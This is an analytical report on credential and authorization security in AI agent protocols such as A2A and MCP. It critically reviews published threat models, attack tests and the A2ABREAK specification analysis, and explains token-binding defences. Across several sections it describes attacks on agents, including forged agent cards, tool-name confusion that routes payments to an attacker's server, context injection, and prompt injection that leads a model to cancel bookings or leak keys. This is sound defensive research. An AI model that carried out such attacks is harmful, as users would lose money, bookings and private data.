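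Louck and colleagues combine specific transactions into one approval request. In their example, the agent first asks for permission to share only the dates when the user is free. Once it has found a suitable trip, it asks the user to approve $1,000 for a hotel, $500 for a flight and $50 for a taxi. The bank then asks the user to confirm with a text-message code or a biometric check such as a fingerprint. If the bank confirms the three payments together, the user has to act three times, once each to share the dates, approve the payments and confirm them with the bank. Approving and confirming each payment separately would raise the total to seven.

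Combining exact payments reduces the number of requests while still showing the user every amount and recipient. But the agent has to know every price before it asks. If the taxi turns out to cost $65, the agent must ask again or find another taxi. For open-ended work, such as the engineer's slow checkout, nobody can list the actions in advance, so the agent has to ask along the way unless the engineer grants a broad permission.

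### Whether consent belongs in the protocol

In its 2025 documentation, Google says authorization depends on the agent's implementation, the data it handles and the company's policies. A single consent procedure for all agents would be too strict for a flight search or too loose for a hospital record, which is the argument for letting each agent's developer decide how consent works. A similar argument applies against a single token lifetime.

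Existing identity systems already provide much of the approval process. Banks have their own consent screens, and European payment rules require strong customer authentication, such as a code or a fingerprint, for certain transactions. AGNTCY's identity service lets administrators mark a tool as needing approval. When an agent tries to use that tool, the service sends a registered device a notification showing the calling agent, the agent or server it is calling, and the tool. None of this requires a change to A2A. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft on authentication and authorization for agents, likewise applies existing standards such as OAuth and identifies their gaps, without defining a new protocol.

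If A2A messages had a consent field, a booking agent could use it to tell the bank that the user had approved a payment, but the bank couldn't verify the claim from that field alone. It would still need to ask the user directly or check a signed approval from a party it trusts.

The case for putting consent in the protocol depends on agents working across companies. Auth0, an identity-software company that worked with Google on authorization for A2A, included how a user consents when a client acts for her in its list of open questions, and wrote that the protocol should provide good answers. The draft AAuth protocol at the IETF starts from a similar concern, since agents have to explain what they are doing and why, and they work across organisations that don't automatically trust one another.

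Without a common format, each developer invents one. When a request lacks the necessary token, MuleSoft's gateway replies with details of where to get one. Docs.rs' *a2a-rust 0.1.0*, a software kit for Rust, has its own fields for the address the user should visit, the type of authentication, the scopes and an explanation for a human reader. An assistant that works with many companies can't rely on finding the same information in the same place. It may have to let its model interpret each request, which makes omissions and errors more likely.

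Lotfi and colleagues go further, arguing that leaving the limits on credentials to implementers creates exploitable gaps even when every agent complies with the specification. Their method partly assumes this conclusion, because it excludes gaps that the designers left open on purpose but does not count a vague reference to implementers as a deliberate choice. Section 7.6.4 would replace the vague wording with an explicit statement that A2A does not define the scope of an approval. Auth scope amplification might then no longer qualify as a vulnerability under their test, although an agent could accumulate just as many credentials as before.

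The protocol could reasonably define the form of the request and leave the decision to the companies involved. A2A could require every request to name the agent that needs permission, the action, the purpose and an end date, in fields that software can read. The hospital could still require a doctor's approval, and the bank a fingerprint. These fields would show the user when a request for €60 came with a thirty-day permission, but they would not make the bank offer narrower permissions.

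Extensions offer a way to try this without changing the core protocol. The A2A Project's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), published in May, is named after a standard for presenting digitally signed credentials. It is experimental, and the project warned that it may still change in ways that break existing software. An agent can mark an extension as required on its card. A travel company that required a consent extension could refuse clients that don't support it, but would lose their bookings. If the company made the extension optional, older clients could keep sending requests without it.

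## How the protocols were analysed, and how reliable the findings are

A small number of published analyses identified most of the weaknesses described so far. Some researchers attacked running software, one team built a formal model of the A2A specification, and others read the protocol documents and worked out what could go wrong. These methods produce evidence of very different strength, although the researchers often present their findings with equal confidence.

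### Early threat models of A2A

Security teams usually write a threat model, an organised list of ways to attack a system, before they test anything. In *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol*, Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025) present one for A2A, which they wrote in the month that Google launched the protocol. They used MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent system into seven layers, from the language model up to the wider market of agents, and looked for threats at each layer.

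In one threat, an attacker publishes a forged agent card at a misspelled version of a company's web address, and clients send their tasks there. In another, an attacker captures a valid request and sends it again, so the remote agent does the same job twice. Both are worth guarding against, but a threat model doesn't show how often either attack would work. To repeat a request, for example, an attacker must first capture it, which is difficult over an encrypted connection.

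The analysis is also out of date, because Habler and colleagues describe a version of A2A with six task states, none of which is the authorization-required state. They therefore couldn't examine how agents now ask for permission during a task, the stage where Lotfi and colleagues later found four of their eleven weaknesses.

In their May 2025 proposal, Louck and colleagues name six weaknesses in how A2A handles sensitive data. Apart from their small n8n experiment, their evidence is other research and publicly recorded flaws in products including GitLab, Apple's operating systems and software from the data-protection company Acronis. These flaws show that developers make such mistakes, but not that A2A causes them.

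Louck and colleagues also contradict themselves in their proposal. In the overview, they credit A2A with fine-grained permissions and with messages that contain consent fields, but in the next section they list the lack of precise permissions and of any consent mechanism among A2A's weaknesses. They propose a new task state in which an agent waits for the user's consent, and contrast it with the state in which an agent waits for more information. They don't mention the authorization-required state, which A2A already had in version 0.2.1.

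### How a claim about tokens spread

The claim that A2A tokens stay valid for hours or days began in the May 2025 proposal, which Louck and colleagues cited for it in November. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) lists the same two problems with A2A tokens, long lifetimes and broad scopes, under almost the same headings. It also gives long-lived tokens as a reason for one of A2A's risk ratings.

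The claim appears in three papers, but none of them measured the lifetime of any A2A tokens, so the repetition doesn't amount to three independent checks.

The claim applies only partly to version 1.0, because A2A lets the services that issue tokens set their lifetimes and scopes. Anbiaee and colleagues are inconsistent about scopes. In their list of threats, they describe A2A's tokens as typically coarse, but in their risk tables they say that scoped tokens limit the damage an attacker can do.

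Some percentages in the November paper also have an uncertain basis. Louck and colleagues report that simulated attacks made A2A agents disclose secrets 60–90% of the time, citing their own earlier proposal, but the July 2025 version of that proposal contains no success rates. They cite the proposal under a changed title, so a later version may include the rates. They also cite one paper about web fraud attacks on groups of agents for six rates, including 66% for replayed requests, 40% for impersonation and 80% for injected commands. They misread the 18.5% figure about website logins, so it would be unwise to reuse these numbers without checking the original.

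### MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP compared

Anbiaee and colleagues compared four protocols on twelve weaknesses. For each one, they rated the likelihood of an attack and its impact from 1 (low) to 3 (high), then multiplied the two ratings. A product of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 or 4 means medium, and 6 or 9 means high. For example, a weakness with medium likelihood and high impact scores 2 × 3 = 6, a high risk.

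They grouped the weaknesses by when they arise. Creation is when an agent registers and others decide whether to trust it, operation is when it does its work, and updating is when its software or permissions change. They describe the overall results as follows:

| Stage | MCP | A2A | Agora | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Higher than A2A | Middle of the range | Higher than A2A | Low to medium |
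| Operation | High | Moderate | High | Mixed |
| Updating | High | Medium to high | High | Lower than the others |

ANP does best mainly because its agents prove their identity with cryptographic keys. This makes impersonation difficult, but it doesn't limit what a genuine agent may do. Anbiaee and colleagues also note that an ANP agent's credentials may remain valid after an update that should have ended them.

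Agora does badly because its agents agree on formats by exchanging documents, and the protocol doesn't require them to check that a document is genuine. An attacker could spread a forged document or persuade agents to accept an outdated one. Negotiating in ordinary language may also reveal more about an agent's task than a fixed format would.

These ratings are informed opinions. Anbiaee and colleagues say they worked from the protocols' designs rather than from incidents, because few public systems use the protocols yet. They also found no earlier security analysis of Agora or ANP to compare their ratings with.

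The ratings for A2A show how much a protocol's rating depends on the rater. Anbiaee and colleagues put A2A in the middle, largely because they count OAuth as a protection. In their November comparison with CORAL and ACP, Louck and colleagues rate A2A as vulnerable on every weakness that applies to it, largely because of the gaps OAuth leaves. The two teams compared A2A with different protocols, but neither tested it, so their results can't settle the disagreement.

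Anbiaee and colleagues did run one experiment, on MCP. They built a small payment assistant and connected it to two MCP servers, one genuine and one belonging to an attacker. Both offered a payment tool with the same name, so the assistant's software had to choose between them:

| How the software chose | Condition | Calls to the attacker's tool |
|---|---|---|
| First tool in the list | Genuine server came first | 0 of 100 |
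| First tool in the list | Attacker's server came first | 100 of 100 |
| Best description | Genuine tool had the better description | 0 of 100 |
| Best description | Attacker's tool had the better description | 100 of 100 |
| Best description, with ties broken at random | Both descriptions were identical | 52 of 100 |

The results follow almost directly from the rules the researchers gave the software. A program that always takes the first tool will take the attacker's tool if it comes first, and 52 out of 100 is about what a coin toss would give. The experiment proves that MCP itself doesn't stop a payment request from going to the wrong server, but it doesn't show how many real MCP programs choose tools this way. A program can avoid the confusion by adding the server's name to each tool's name. The attacker also has to get a server onto the user's list beforehand.

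### The CORAL and ACP tests

Louck and colleagues' November paper contains stronger evidence about CORAL, because they attacked its official server. They first listed fourteen weaknesses in five groups: authentication, authorization, confidentiality, data integrity, and availability and other risks specific to one protocol. They then wrote a program that ran nine kinds of attack against the server, 50 times each. Three attacks succeeded every time:

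- **Wrong key:** The program connected to a session with the correct session identifier but an incorrect secret key. The server didn't check the key, so the program could read the session's messages.
- **Made-up agent:** The program connected under the name of an agent that did not belong to the session. The server recorded the mismatch in its log but left the connection open.
- **Flooding:** The program opened 20 sessions and 20 connections in quick succession, and the server did nothing to slow it down.

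The first two matter most for credentials. An outsider who learns a session identifier can read any payment tokens that agents send each other in that session. This resembles context injection in A2A.

CORAL's server also blocked several attacks every time. It rejected altered and replayed messages, kept each session's data out of the others, and revealed nothing about its internal software in error messages. However, the test of altered messages was narrow, because the server rejected them for not arriving through an active connection, and other tests showed that an attacker can get one with a wrong key. An attacker might therefore be able to send altered messages through such a connection, a possibility Louck and colleagues leave for future work.

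A server that never checks a key will accept a wrong one every time, so 50 successes in 50 attempts show only that the result wasn't an accident. They don't show how many companies run this server or whether a later version has fixed it.

The ACP results are much weaker. Louck and colleagues built their own simulation of an ACP system and deliberately made it check only some message signatures. They ran 50 trials of a vacation booking with invented passport numbers and payment details. Altered and replayed messages got through, passport numbers leaked, and some impersonation attempts succeeded. This shows what can happen if developers leave out ACP's optional protections. Louck and colleagues say such omissions are common, but their simulation can't confirm that. ACP had already merged into A2A by the time they published.

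They ran no attacks on A2A and rated it entirely from the literature, including their own May proposal. Even so, they gave all three protocols an "exposure score" on the same scale, adding 1 for each confirmed weakness and 0.5 for each partial one. A2A scores 12, ACP 9 and CORAL 7.

The score for CORAL doesn't match their own detailed results. Their summary counts five confirmed weaknesses and four partial ones. Their full table lists four confirmed weaknesses, three that CORAL prevents, and seven "theoretical" ones that they didn't test. CORAL's score depends almost entirely on how one counts those seven:

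| Value of each untested weakness | CORAL's score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 11 |

All twelve of A2A's weaknesses are untested in the same sense, and each counts as 1. Under the same rule for CORAL, the scores would be 12 for A2A and 11 for CORAL, so the published gap is not good evidence that CORAL is safer. CoralOS's *The Security Dichotomy in Agent Communication Protocols*, the CORAL project's own account of the study, does state that the A2A part came from the literature.

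### Attacks on A2A's sample agents

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASECBENCH*, ran six kinds of attack against the A2A project's official sample agents in travel, healthcare and finance, and several succeeded every time. They also gave the agents ordinary tasks, because an agent that resists attacks by refusing every request is not useful.

Two of the attacks could expose credentials or private data. In one, an agent had to tell a genuine agent card from ten forgeries with small changes. The attack counted as successful unless the agent accepted the genuine card and rejected all ten forgeries. An agent that picked one card at random would fail ten times out of eleven (91%), so a high attack success rate on this test is less alarming than it sounds.

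In the other, the attacker sent a message linking to a file at an address inside the remote agent's network. The attack succeeded if the agent fetched the file and returned a secret the researchers had planted there. This is the same type of request forgery that amit-raut reported in A2A's Python kit, except that the address comes from a message instead of an agent card.

Sample agents exist to show developers how a protocol works, and a bank would presumably add protections before using one. Li and colleagues also describe the project as it stood five months after its launch, so they probably tested a version before 1.0. Their results are still useful because developers often begin with sample code and then have to remember to add any protection it lacks.

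### How A2ABREAK analyses the specification

Lotfi and colleagues call A2ABREAK (September 2026) the first systematic security analysis of A2A, although Li and colleagues had already published theirs. Unlike that earlier analysis, A2ABREAK turns the specification into a state machine, a list of every condition a system can be in and every event that moves it from one to another. For example, a task moves from "working" to "authorization-required" when the agent needs permission.

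The process has six steps, and language models do much of the work:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the specification twice, once for definitions and once for rules that contain words such as MUST or SHOULD. Lotfi and colleagues merge the results and check them against the original text, which leaves 929 statements.
2. A simple program keeps the 283 statements that describe states or changes of state. Most of the others say which fields a message must contain.
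3. Claude Opus 4.6 builds a separate state machine for each of A2A's six stages. The researchers' software joins them and removes duplicates, leaving 37 states and 76 transitions between them.
4. The model searches the result for missing protections, such as a sensitive step that an agent can reach without an authorization check. Five searches produced 17 different candidates.
5. The model then tries to disprove each candidate. It goes through the attack step by step and looks for any rule that would stop it. Sixteen candidates passed.
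6. Three of the researchers reviewed those 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate, and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attack.

The analysis assumes that every party, including the attacker, follows each MUST and SHOULD in the specification and turns on every optional safeguard. It also assumes that the attacker has valid credentials and can't break encryption. A weakness that survives these conditions is serious in that developers can't remove it just by following the specification more carefully.

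The same assumption excludes many ordinary failures. A2ABREAK would never report an API key pasted into an agent card or a server that does not check a token's audience, because in each case somebody has ignored the specification's advice. It would also miss a flaw like the one in CORAL's server, which did not check a key it was supposed to. A typical A2A system could therefore have more or fewer weaknesses than the eleven findings suggest.

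### What the accuracy figures measure

Lotfi and colleagues report a precision of 73.3% and an F1 score of 84.6%. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real. Excluding the duplicate, 15 candidates passed step 5 and 11 of them were real, which gives the 73.3%.

Recall is the share of all real flaws that a method finds. F1 combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

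With a precision of 73.3%, F1 can be 84.6% only if recall is 100%:

2 × 0.733 × 1 ÷ (0.733 + 1) = 0.846

The 100% recall means that the automated check in step 5 didn't reject any real flaws among the 17 candidates. It doesn't show that A2ABREAK found every flaw in A2A, because nobody has a complete list to compare it with, and a flaw that never became a candidate doesn't count as missed. If the pipeline overlooked five flaws, for example, its recall would be 11 ÷ 16, or 69%, and its F1 score would fall to 71%. If it overlooked eleven, recall would be 50% and F1 would be 59%.

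The method may overlook things. Lotfi and colleagues also ran it on 14 older protocols whose state machines other researchers had already checked by hand. It found 104 of the 108 known states but only 210 of the 297 known transitions, so it missed 29% of the transitions. It produced 804 transitions in total, and Lotfi and colleagues attribute the extra ones to behaviour that the specifications define but the reference diagrams leave out.

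For these counts, a language model judged whether differently named states meant the same thing. Under the benchmark's stricter name matching, A2ABREAK had the highest transition recall of the ten systems compared, but its transition F1 score was 0.275, behind DeepSeek's chat model at 0.367.

If the A2A state machine is missing a transition, an attack that uses it may never become a candidate. The reference diagrams can't be used to check A2A's state machine for missing transitions, because A2A wasn't one of the 14 protocols.

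The precision figure also depends heavily on the human reviewers. Leaving aside the duplicate, five of the 17 candidates were not real flaws. The automated check caught only one of these, and the researchers caught the other four. They say they spent about 15 minutes or less on each finding, with the pipeline pointing them to the relevant passages. That is little time to confirm that a long specification contains no rule against an attack. The reviewers were also judging the output of their own system, so a review by people outside the project would be more convincing.

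To test whether the state machine was necessary, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked it to find attacks. Two attempts produced nine candidates. All nine failed the same checks, mostly because the specification already prohibited a step that the attack needed. This is good evidence that one simple request to that model wasn't enough, but weaker evidence for the state machine, because A2ABREAK also used more searches and narrower questions, and the researchers didn't test those advantages separately. Later models may also do better without a state machine.

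A single run costs $40.97 in model fees, of which $34.67 is for building the state machine and $6.30 is for one search with its automated check. The 17 candidates came from five searches, so the published result probably cost between $54 and $66, depending on how often the researchers repeated the check. These figures exclude the researchers' time. Even so, the method is very cheap compared with an earlier analysis of mobile phone protocols, cited by Lotfi and colleagues, in which experts spent about 2,800 hours labelling the text. The A2A project could afford to run A2ABREAK on every new version of the protocol, provided that somebody reviews the results.

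### Which findings have further support

Lotfi and colleagues used formal models to check three of their findings: context injection, multi-hop identity loss and unverified skill claims. For context injection and skill claims they used Alloy, which takes a small system, such as one with a few clients and conversations, and searches every arrangement of it for one that breaks a stated rule. For identity loss they wrote a model in the TLA+ language and used the program TLC to explore the sequences of steps that the model allows.

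In all three cases, the attack worked until the researchers added their fix. This rules out some mistakes in reasoning, such as proposing an attack that requires an impossible step. But the researchers wrote the models themselves. If they misread a protection in the specification, the model will have the same error, and the software will confirm an attack that a compliant agent would block.

A2ABREAK didn't run any of its eleven attacks against working agents and lists such tests as future work. Other people have supplied some of the missing evidence for two of the findings. Six months before A2ABREAK, amit-raut had reported context injection in the Python kit, with a severity of 8.6 out of 10. Eon's engineers, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, had run into the missing user identity in their own system. They added that A2A doesn't carry enough information about where an answer came from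 for a second person to check it.

Context injection is therefore the best supported of the eleven findings, with evidence from the specification, a formal model and real software. Identity loss comes next, although Eon's engineers reported only the missing information, not credential theft. The eight findings without a formal model depend mainly on the pipeline and its authors' review. Some, such as the lack of a time limit on paused tasks, are easy to verify by reading the specification. Others, such as auth scope amplification, still need a worked example of an attack.

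### Whether a deliberate gap is a vulnerability

The A2A specification often defines what agents should achieve but leaves the method to developers. How many of the eleven findings count as vulnerabilities depends partly on whether this is a flaw in the protocol.

Lotfi and colleagues set two rules in advance for what their pipeline treats as a vulnerability. A vague reference to implementers doesn't count as a deliberate choice, and a required outcome without a method for achieving it counts as a missing protection. Under these rules, conversation ownership is a vulnerability because A2A requires authorization but doesn't say who owns a conversation. Someone who rejects the second rule could instead conclude that an agent that lets strangers into conversations violates A2A's authorization requirement.

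The main argument given for analysing the specification is that every compliant product inherits its gaps. A company can test its own agent thoroughly and never discover them, because the agent does what the specification says.

The opposing view is that a communication protocol shouldn't define who may do what. HTTP, which carries web pages, delivers bank statements and public news articles the same way, and its lack of rules about who may read them isn't considered a vulnerability. The maintainer of A2A's Python kit took a similar position on shared conversations. Palo Alto Networks also attributes A2A's risks to implementation and use, in a guide that lists a coordination team from Google.

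To decide between these views, it helps to ask whether one company could close the gap alone. Without anyone else's agreement, a travel company could record who started each conversation, end a stream when the client's token expires, check callback addresses, and set a deadline for paused tasks. The specification should probably recommend these measures more clearly, and software kits should apply them by default, but leaving them to developers is at least workable.

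The travel company can't solve identity loss this way. Its booking agent can't find out who started a task three hops earlier unless every agent in between passes that information on in a form the others can understand and verify. The same is true of a loop in which agents wait for one another. Developers can't solve these problems separately, so the case for a common rule is much stronger here. Unverified skill claims are harder to classify, since a common certificate format would help only if trustworthy certifiers existed.

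By this test, context injection is mostly a problem of unsafe defaults, though Lotfi and colleagues consider it one of the two most severe findings. Both judgements can be right, because the user loses the same private data whether the fault lies in the specification or in the software kit. The classification only helps to decide who should fix it.

Lotfi and colleagues reported context injection and identity loss together with proposed fixes, and A2A's steering committee is working with them on both. This suggests that the committee takes the problems seriously, and it goes further than the Python kit's maintainer did in March. But Lotfi and colleagues don't report any agreed wording, or say whether the committee accepts that these are vulnerabilities in the protocol.

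By contrast, on a related question, the draft of section 7.6.4 deliberately leaves others to define what an approval means. Its limits concern approvals, so they wouldn't stop a stranger from entering a conversation or help the user identify which agent in a chain had asked for her permission.

Lotfi and colleagues would accept either a new field in the core protocol or a standard extension as a fix for identity loss. An extension would be easier to introduce because companies could adopt it one at a time. But if the booking agent in the middle of a chain doesn't support it, the hotel agent at the end still can't verify whose trip it is arranging.

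## Tokens limited to one recipient, one holder and a short time

A travel company can use existing standards to make its own credentials harder to misuse without waiting for A2A to fix identity loss. These standards can limit how long a token works, where it works and who can use it. A2A leaves these limits to developers, while MCP requires some of them.

### Short lifetimes and single use

Suppose the user's assistant works on her trip for eight hours and needs access to the booking agent throughout. The authorization server could issue one eight-hour token or a series of five-minute tokens:

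| | Eight-hour token | Five-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens issued in eight hours | 1 | 96 |
| Average time left when a thief copies one at a random moment | 4 hours | 2.5 minutes |
| Time left when a contractor finds one in a log, an hour after its issue | 7 hours | None |
| Tokens issued in eight hours for 1,000 assistants | 1,000 | 96,000 |

The extra load is small, since 96,000 tokens in eight hours is about three per second. Failed renewals are a bigger problem. If each renewal fails one time in a thousand and the assistant gives up after any failure, about 9% of its eight-hour tasks fail, because each task needs 95 renewals (1 − 0.999⁹⁵ ≈ 0.09). If it retries each failed renewal once, and the failures are independent, fewer than one task in 10,000 fails.

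When the authorization server goes down, many assistants can fail at once. A ten-minute outage would stop every assistant that uses five-minute tokens, but only about 2% of those that use eight-hour tokens issued at staggered times.

Short lifetimes also limit how long a token can be used after it has been revoked. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time themselves, without checking with the authorization server whether it has been revoked, so they accept a revoked token until it expires.

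But the assistant renews its tokens with a refresh token, and a thief who steals that refresh token can renew them too. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires authorization servers to replace the refresh token each time a public client uses it. A public client is a program, such as a desktop assistant, that can't reliably keep a secret. If a thief has used the refresh token first, the assistant will present the old one at its next renewal, and the server can then cancel the permission. With five-minute tokens, this happens within minutes. If the assistant has already finished its work, though, it never presents the old token, and the thief can keep renewing tokens unnoticed.

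The bank can also limit the €231 payment token to a single use, although a thief may still use it first. To enforce this limit, the bank's servers have to share a record of used tokens. The booking agent also needs a way to check whether a payment went through if the connection drops before the bank replies.

OAuth requires that each sign-in code work only once, but developers don't always enforce this. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found that 6 of the 119 servers they tested accepted codes that had already been used.

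### Why a token for one server should fail at another

Suppose the booking agent and a dishonest tour agent both trust the same authorization server. The user lets her assistant use the tour agent, which receives a token. If the token doesn't name its intended recipient (its "audience"), the tour agent can present it to the booking agent, which verifies the authorization server's signature and grants access to her bookings.

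The standard known as RFC 8707 prevents this as follows:

1. When the assistant requests the token, it adds a "resource" field with the tour agent's address.
2. The authorization server writes that address into the token as its audience and signs the token.
3. The tour agent finds its own address there and accepts the token.
4. If the tour agent presents the token to the booking agent, the booking agent finds the wrong address and refuses.

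The protection depends on step 4. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026), a walk-through of the July 2026 rules, calls the binding worthless if the receiving server doesn't check it. MCP requires clients to send the resource field even to authorization servers that ignore it, and requires MCP servers to reject any token they can't confirm was meant for them.

MCP also forbids a server from passing a token it receives to another service. Passing it on would have the same drawbacks as replaying the user's token to the hotel agent. An MCP server that calls an airline must instead get a separate token from the airline's authorization server.

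The drawback of this rule is that the MCP server has to store credentials for every service it calls. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 connected to outside services on users' behalf. Such a server would hold credentials for other services, as Drift did. An audience restriction wouldn't have stopped the Drift thefts, because the attackers used the Salesforce tokens at Salesforce, where they were valid.

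### Tokens that need a secret key

A sender-constrained token works only for a party that can prove it has a particular secret key. Both common methods use a key pair. The owner signs with the private key, which it never shares, and others check the signatures with the public key.

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession and standardised as RFC 9449, uses signed messages:

1. The assistant creates a key pair.
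2. It requests a token and attaches a "proof", a small message containing its public key and signed with its private key.
3. The authorization server checks the signature and puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
4. For each request to the booking agent, the assistant signs a new proof. This contains the request's web address and method, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
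5. The booking agent checks the signature and compares these details with the request. It also checks that the key matches the fingerprint in the token.

The contractor who copies the token from a log can't sign a proof with the holder's key, so the booking agent refuses the request. If the contractor signs with a different key, its fingerprint doesn't match the one in the token. A copied proof also stops working after a short time.

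Until then, someone who captures both a token and its proof may be able to reuse them. The proof doesn't cover the request body. MCP and one of A2A's connection types send every operation to the same address with the same method, so a proof captured from a request to look up a booking could accompany a request to cancel it. Servers can prevent this by storing the identifiers of recent proofs and rejecting repeats.

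Mutual TLS, standardised for OAuth tokens as RFC 8705, checks the key when the two sides connect:

1. The assistant connects to the authorization server, presents a certificate containing its public key, and proves that it has the private key.
2. The authorization server issues a token containing a fingerprint of the certificate.
3. The assistant connects to the booking agent with the same certificate and again proves that it has the key.
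4. The booking agent compares the certificate with the fingerprint in the token and refuses the request if they don't match.

A thief who copies the public certificate still can't complete the connection without the private key. Mutual TLS needs no new signature for each request, but it is harder to run. Many companies end encrypted connections at a separate machine in front of their servers, and that machine must reliably pass the certificate details to the servers. Tokens also stop working when the assistant replaces its certificate.

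An A2A agent card can require mutual TLS, but this alone doesn't protect the token. If the authorization server doesn't add the client certificate's fingerprint to the token, or the remote agent doesn't check it, a thief with a different valid certificate may still be able to use the token.

Neither method stops an attacker who controls the assistant. The attacker doesn't need to steal the key, because the assistant will sign the attacker's requests. Prompt injection can have the same effect. If hidden text causes the model to cancel a booking, the surrounding software signs the cancellation as usual. Keeping the key in a hardware chip can prevent the attacker from extracting it, so that the attacker's access ends when the company regains control of the assistant.

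Dantuluri and Sundi's authorization broker ties each token to the program that received it. They confirmed that the broker rejected stolen tokens unless the thief could also present the victim's identity. Sender-constrained tokens like these therefore depend on the security of the holder's keys.

### Where an agent gets its key

If a developer stores the agent's private key in a configuration file, anyone who can copy the file can impersonate the agent. SPIFFE, an open standard for giving running programs an identity, avoids this stored key:

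1. The travel company decides which properties identify its booking agent, such as the machine it runs on and the exact software it contains.
2. When the booking agent starts, it asks a helper program on the same machine for an identity.
3. The helper checks these properties with the operating system.
4. If they match, the company's identity server issues a short-lived certificate with the agent's name, and replaces it automatically before it expires.

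The developer has no permanent key to paste into a card or lose in a file. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the company can also run thousands of copies of the agent without enrolling each one. They rate SPIFFE and a related standards effort as the most mature option for authenticating agents, but note that this authenticates "the container and not the content". The hotel agent can verify that a genuine booking agent is calling, but can't tell whether a malicious hotel review has taken over that agent's model.

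SPIFFE identities can also be signed tokens, but anyone who obtains one can reuse it until it expires, so certificates are safer. Companies can recognise each other's SPIFFE identities only if they exchange the public keys needed to check them. That is practical for two regular partners, but not for an assistant that contacts a hotel agent for the first time.

### How an unknown client identifies itself

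An assistant that has never dealt with a company still has to identify itself to that company's authorization server. In dynamic client registration, it sends its name and a callback address, and the server replies with an identifier. Zhou and colleagues found that 114 of their 119 servers accepted any callback address from an anonymous party. An attacker could exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker registers a program under the assistant's name, with a callback address that the attacker controls.
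2. The attacker sends the user a link to the authorization server's genuine sign-in page.
3. She signs in and approves the request because she recognises the name.
4. The server sends the sign-in code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token to her account.

PKCE doesn't help here, because the attacker started the process and therefore knows the secret.

With a Client ID Metadata Document, the assistant's identifier is a web address where its maker publishes the assistant's name and callback addresses. The authorization server downloads the document and sends codes only to the callback addresses listed in it. An attacker who copies the identifier can't add a callback address without taking over the maker's website.

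This could let the company with ten agents and twenty partners publish ten documents instead of arranging 200 registrations. However, the document only identifies the client, and Dissanayaka says that the authorization server must still decide whom to trust. An attacker can publish a document on another domain, so the server has to refuse unfamiliar domains or rely on the user to notice the wrong one.

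The documents also can't fully protect desktop assistants, which often receive the code at an address on the user's computer. Another program on that computer could listen at the same address. MCP therefore requires authorization servers to show the user the callback's host name, and recommends an extra warning when every callback address is on the user's computer. Zhou and colleagues found that on 72 of the 119 servers, the consent process didn't show the callback address. Downloading the documents exposes the authorization server to request forgery.

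### Keeping keys away from the model

A credential proxy is a program that adds a key to an agent's request after the model has written it, so a hijacked model may misuse the key but can't reveal it. The booking agent could use one to search an airline's flights:

1. The model writes a search request without a key.
2. The proxy checks that the address belongs to the airline and that the agent may make this kind of request.
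3. It adds the airline's key and sends the request.
4. It removes any credentials from the reply before returning it to the model.

Without the check in step 2, the proxy would add the key to requests for any address, and an attacker could use prompt injection to send a request to their own server and collect the key. The proxy must also check redirects, which Google's MCP server once failed to do.

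An MCP server can act as the proxy, since the model only asks for a tool and the server supplies the credential. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that servers running on the user's machine should take credentials from the environment, the settings an operating system gives a program. This keeps the credentials out of the conversation, but an agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to read those settings, so a proxy on a separate machine is safer.

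But a proxy may hold the keys for many agents, so a single break-in could expose them all.

### How MCP tightened its rules

MCP began as a way to connect a model to tools on the same computer, where authentication mattered less. Its authorization rules have changed with every revision since:

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
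| 26 March 2025 | First OAuth rules, with dynamic client registration recommended |
| 18 June 2025 | MCP servers check tokens that an authorization server issues; clients must name the server each token is for |
| 25 November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents preferred over dynamic registration |
| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server replied; dynamic registration deprecated |

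The March version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) rules included an example in which one server both issued and accepted tokens. The June revision separated these roles. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog, the revision also made the resource field mandatory to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens.

The July 2026 revision addresses mix-up attacks, in which an attacker runs one of the authorization servers that an assistant uses and tricks the assistant into sending that server a code issued by an honest one. The assistant must now record which server it expects to answer and reject a reply that names a different server. The revision recommends but does not require that servers include their name in replies. If a server neither includes its name nor has announced that it will, the assistant may continue without the check.

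The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog also forbids clients from reusing one authorization server's credentials at another. It deprecates dynamic registration but keeps it available for older servers. Deprecated features stay for at least twelve months, so the weakness that Zhou and colleagues found most often could persist well into 2027.

Another July change removed MCP's own sessions, so a server that needs to keep information between calls now gives the client an identifier to send back with later tool calls. The model can read this identifier. A server that treats it as proof of access repeats the mistake behind A2A's context injection.

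Under the current rules, authorization is optional, and clients send ordinary bearer tokens. The core rules don't use DPoP or mutual TLS, and they recommend short-lived tokens without specifying a lifetime. When an agent needs another permission, it requests a new token covering both the old permissions and the new one, so a token stolen late in a job may permit much more than one stolen at the start.

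### How many servers comply

Zhou and colleagues made the largest published measurement of MCP authentication. They found 7,973 live remote servers through search engines that index internet-connected machines:

- 3,233 servers (40.55%) required no authentication.
- 2,312 servers (29.00%) used API keys or other fixed tokens.
- 2,428 servers (30.45%) used OAuth.

Most of the sampled open servers were for tests or demonstrations, so the 40.55% is not the share of servers that exposed private data. But one was a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

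All 119 OAuth servers the researchers tested in detail had at least one flaw, and 81 accepted sign-in requests without PKCE or with a weak form of it. The sample wasn't random. The researchers considered only servers with dynamic registration, the source of the most common flaws, and excluded 316 that were probably better protected, because strict company access controls prevented testing. The study also appeared in May 2026, before the latest revision.

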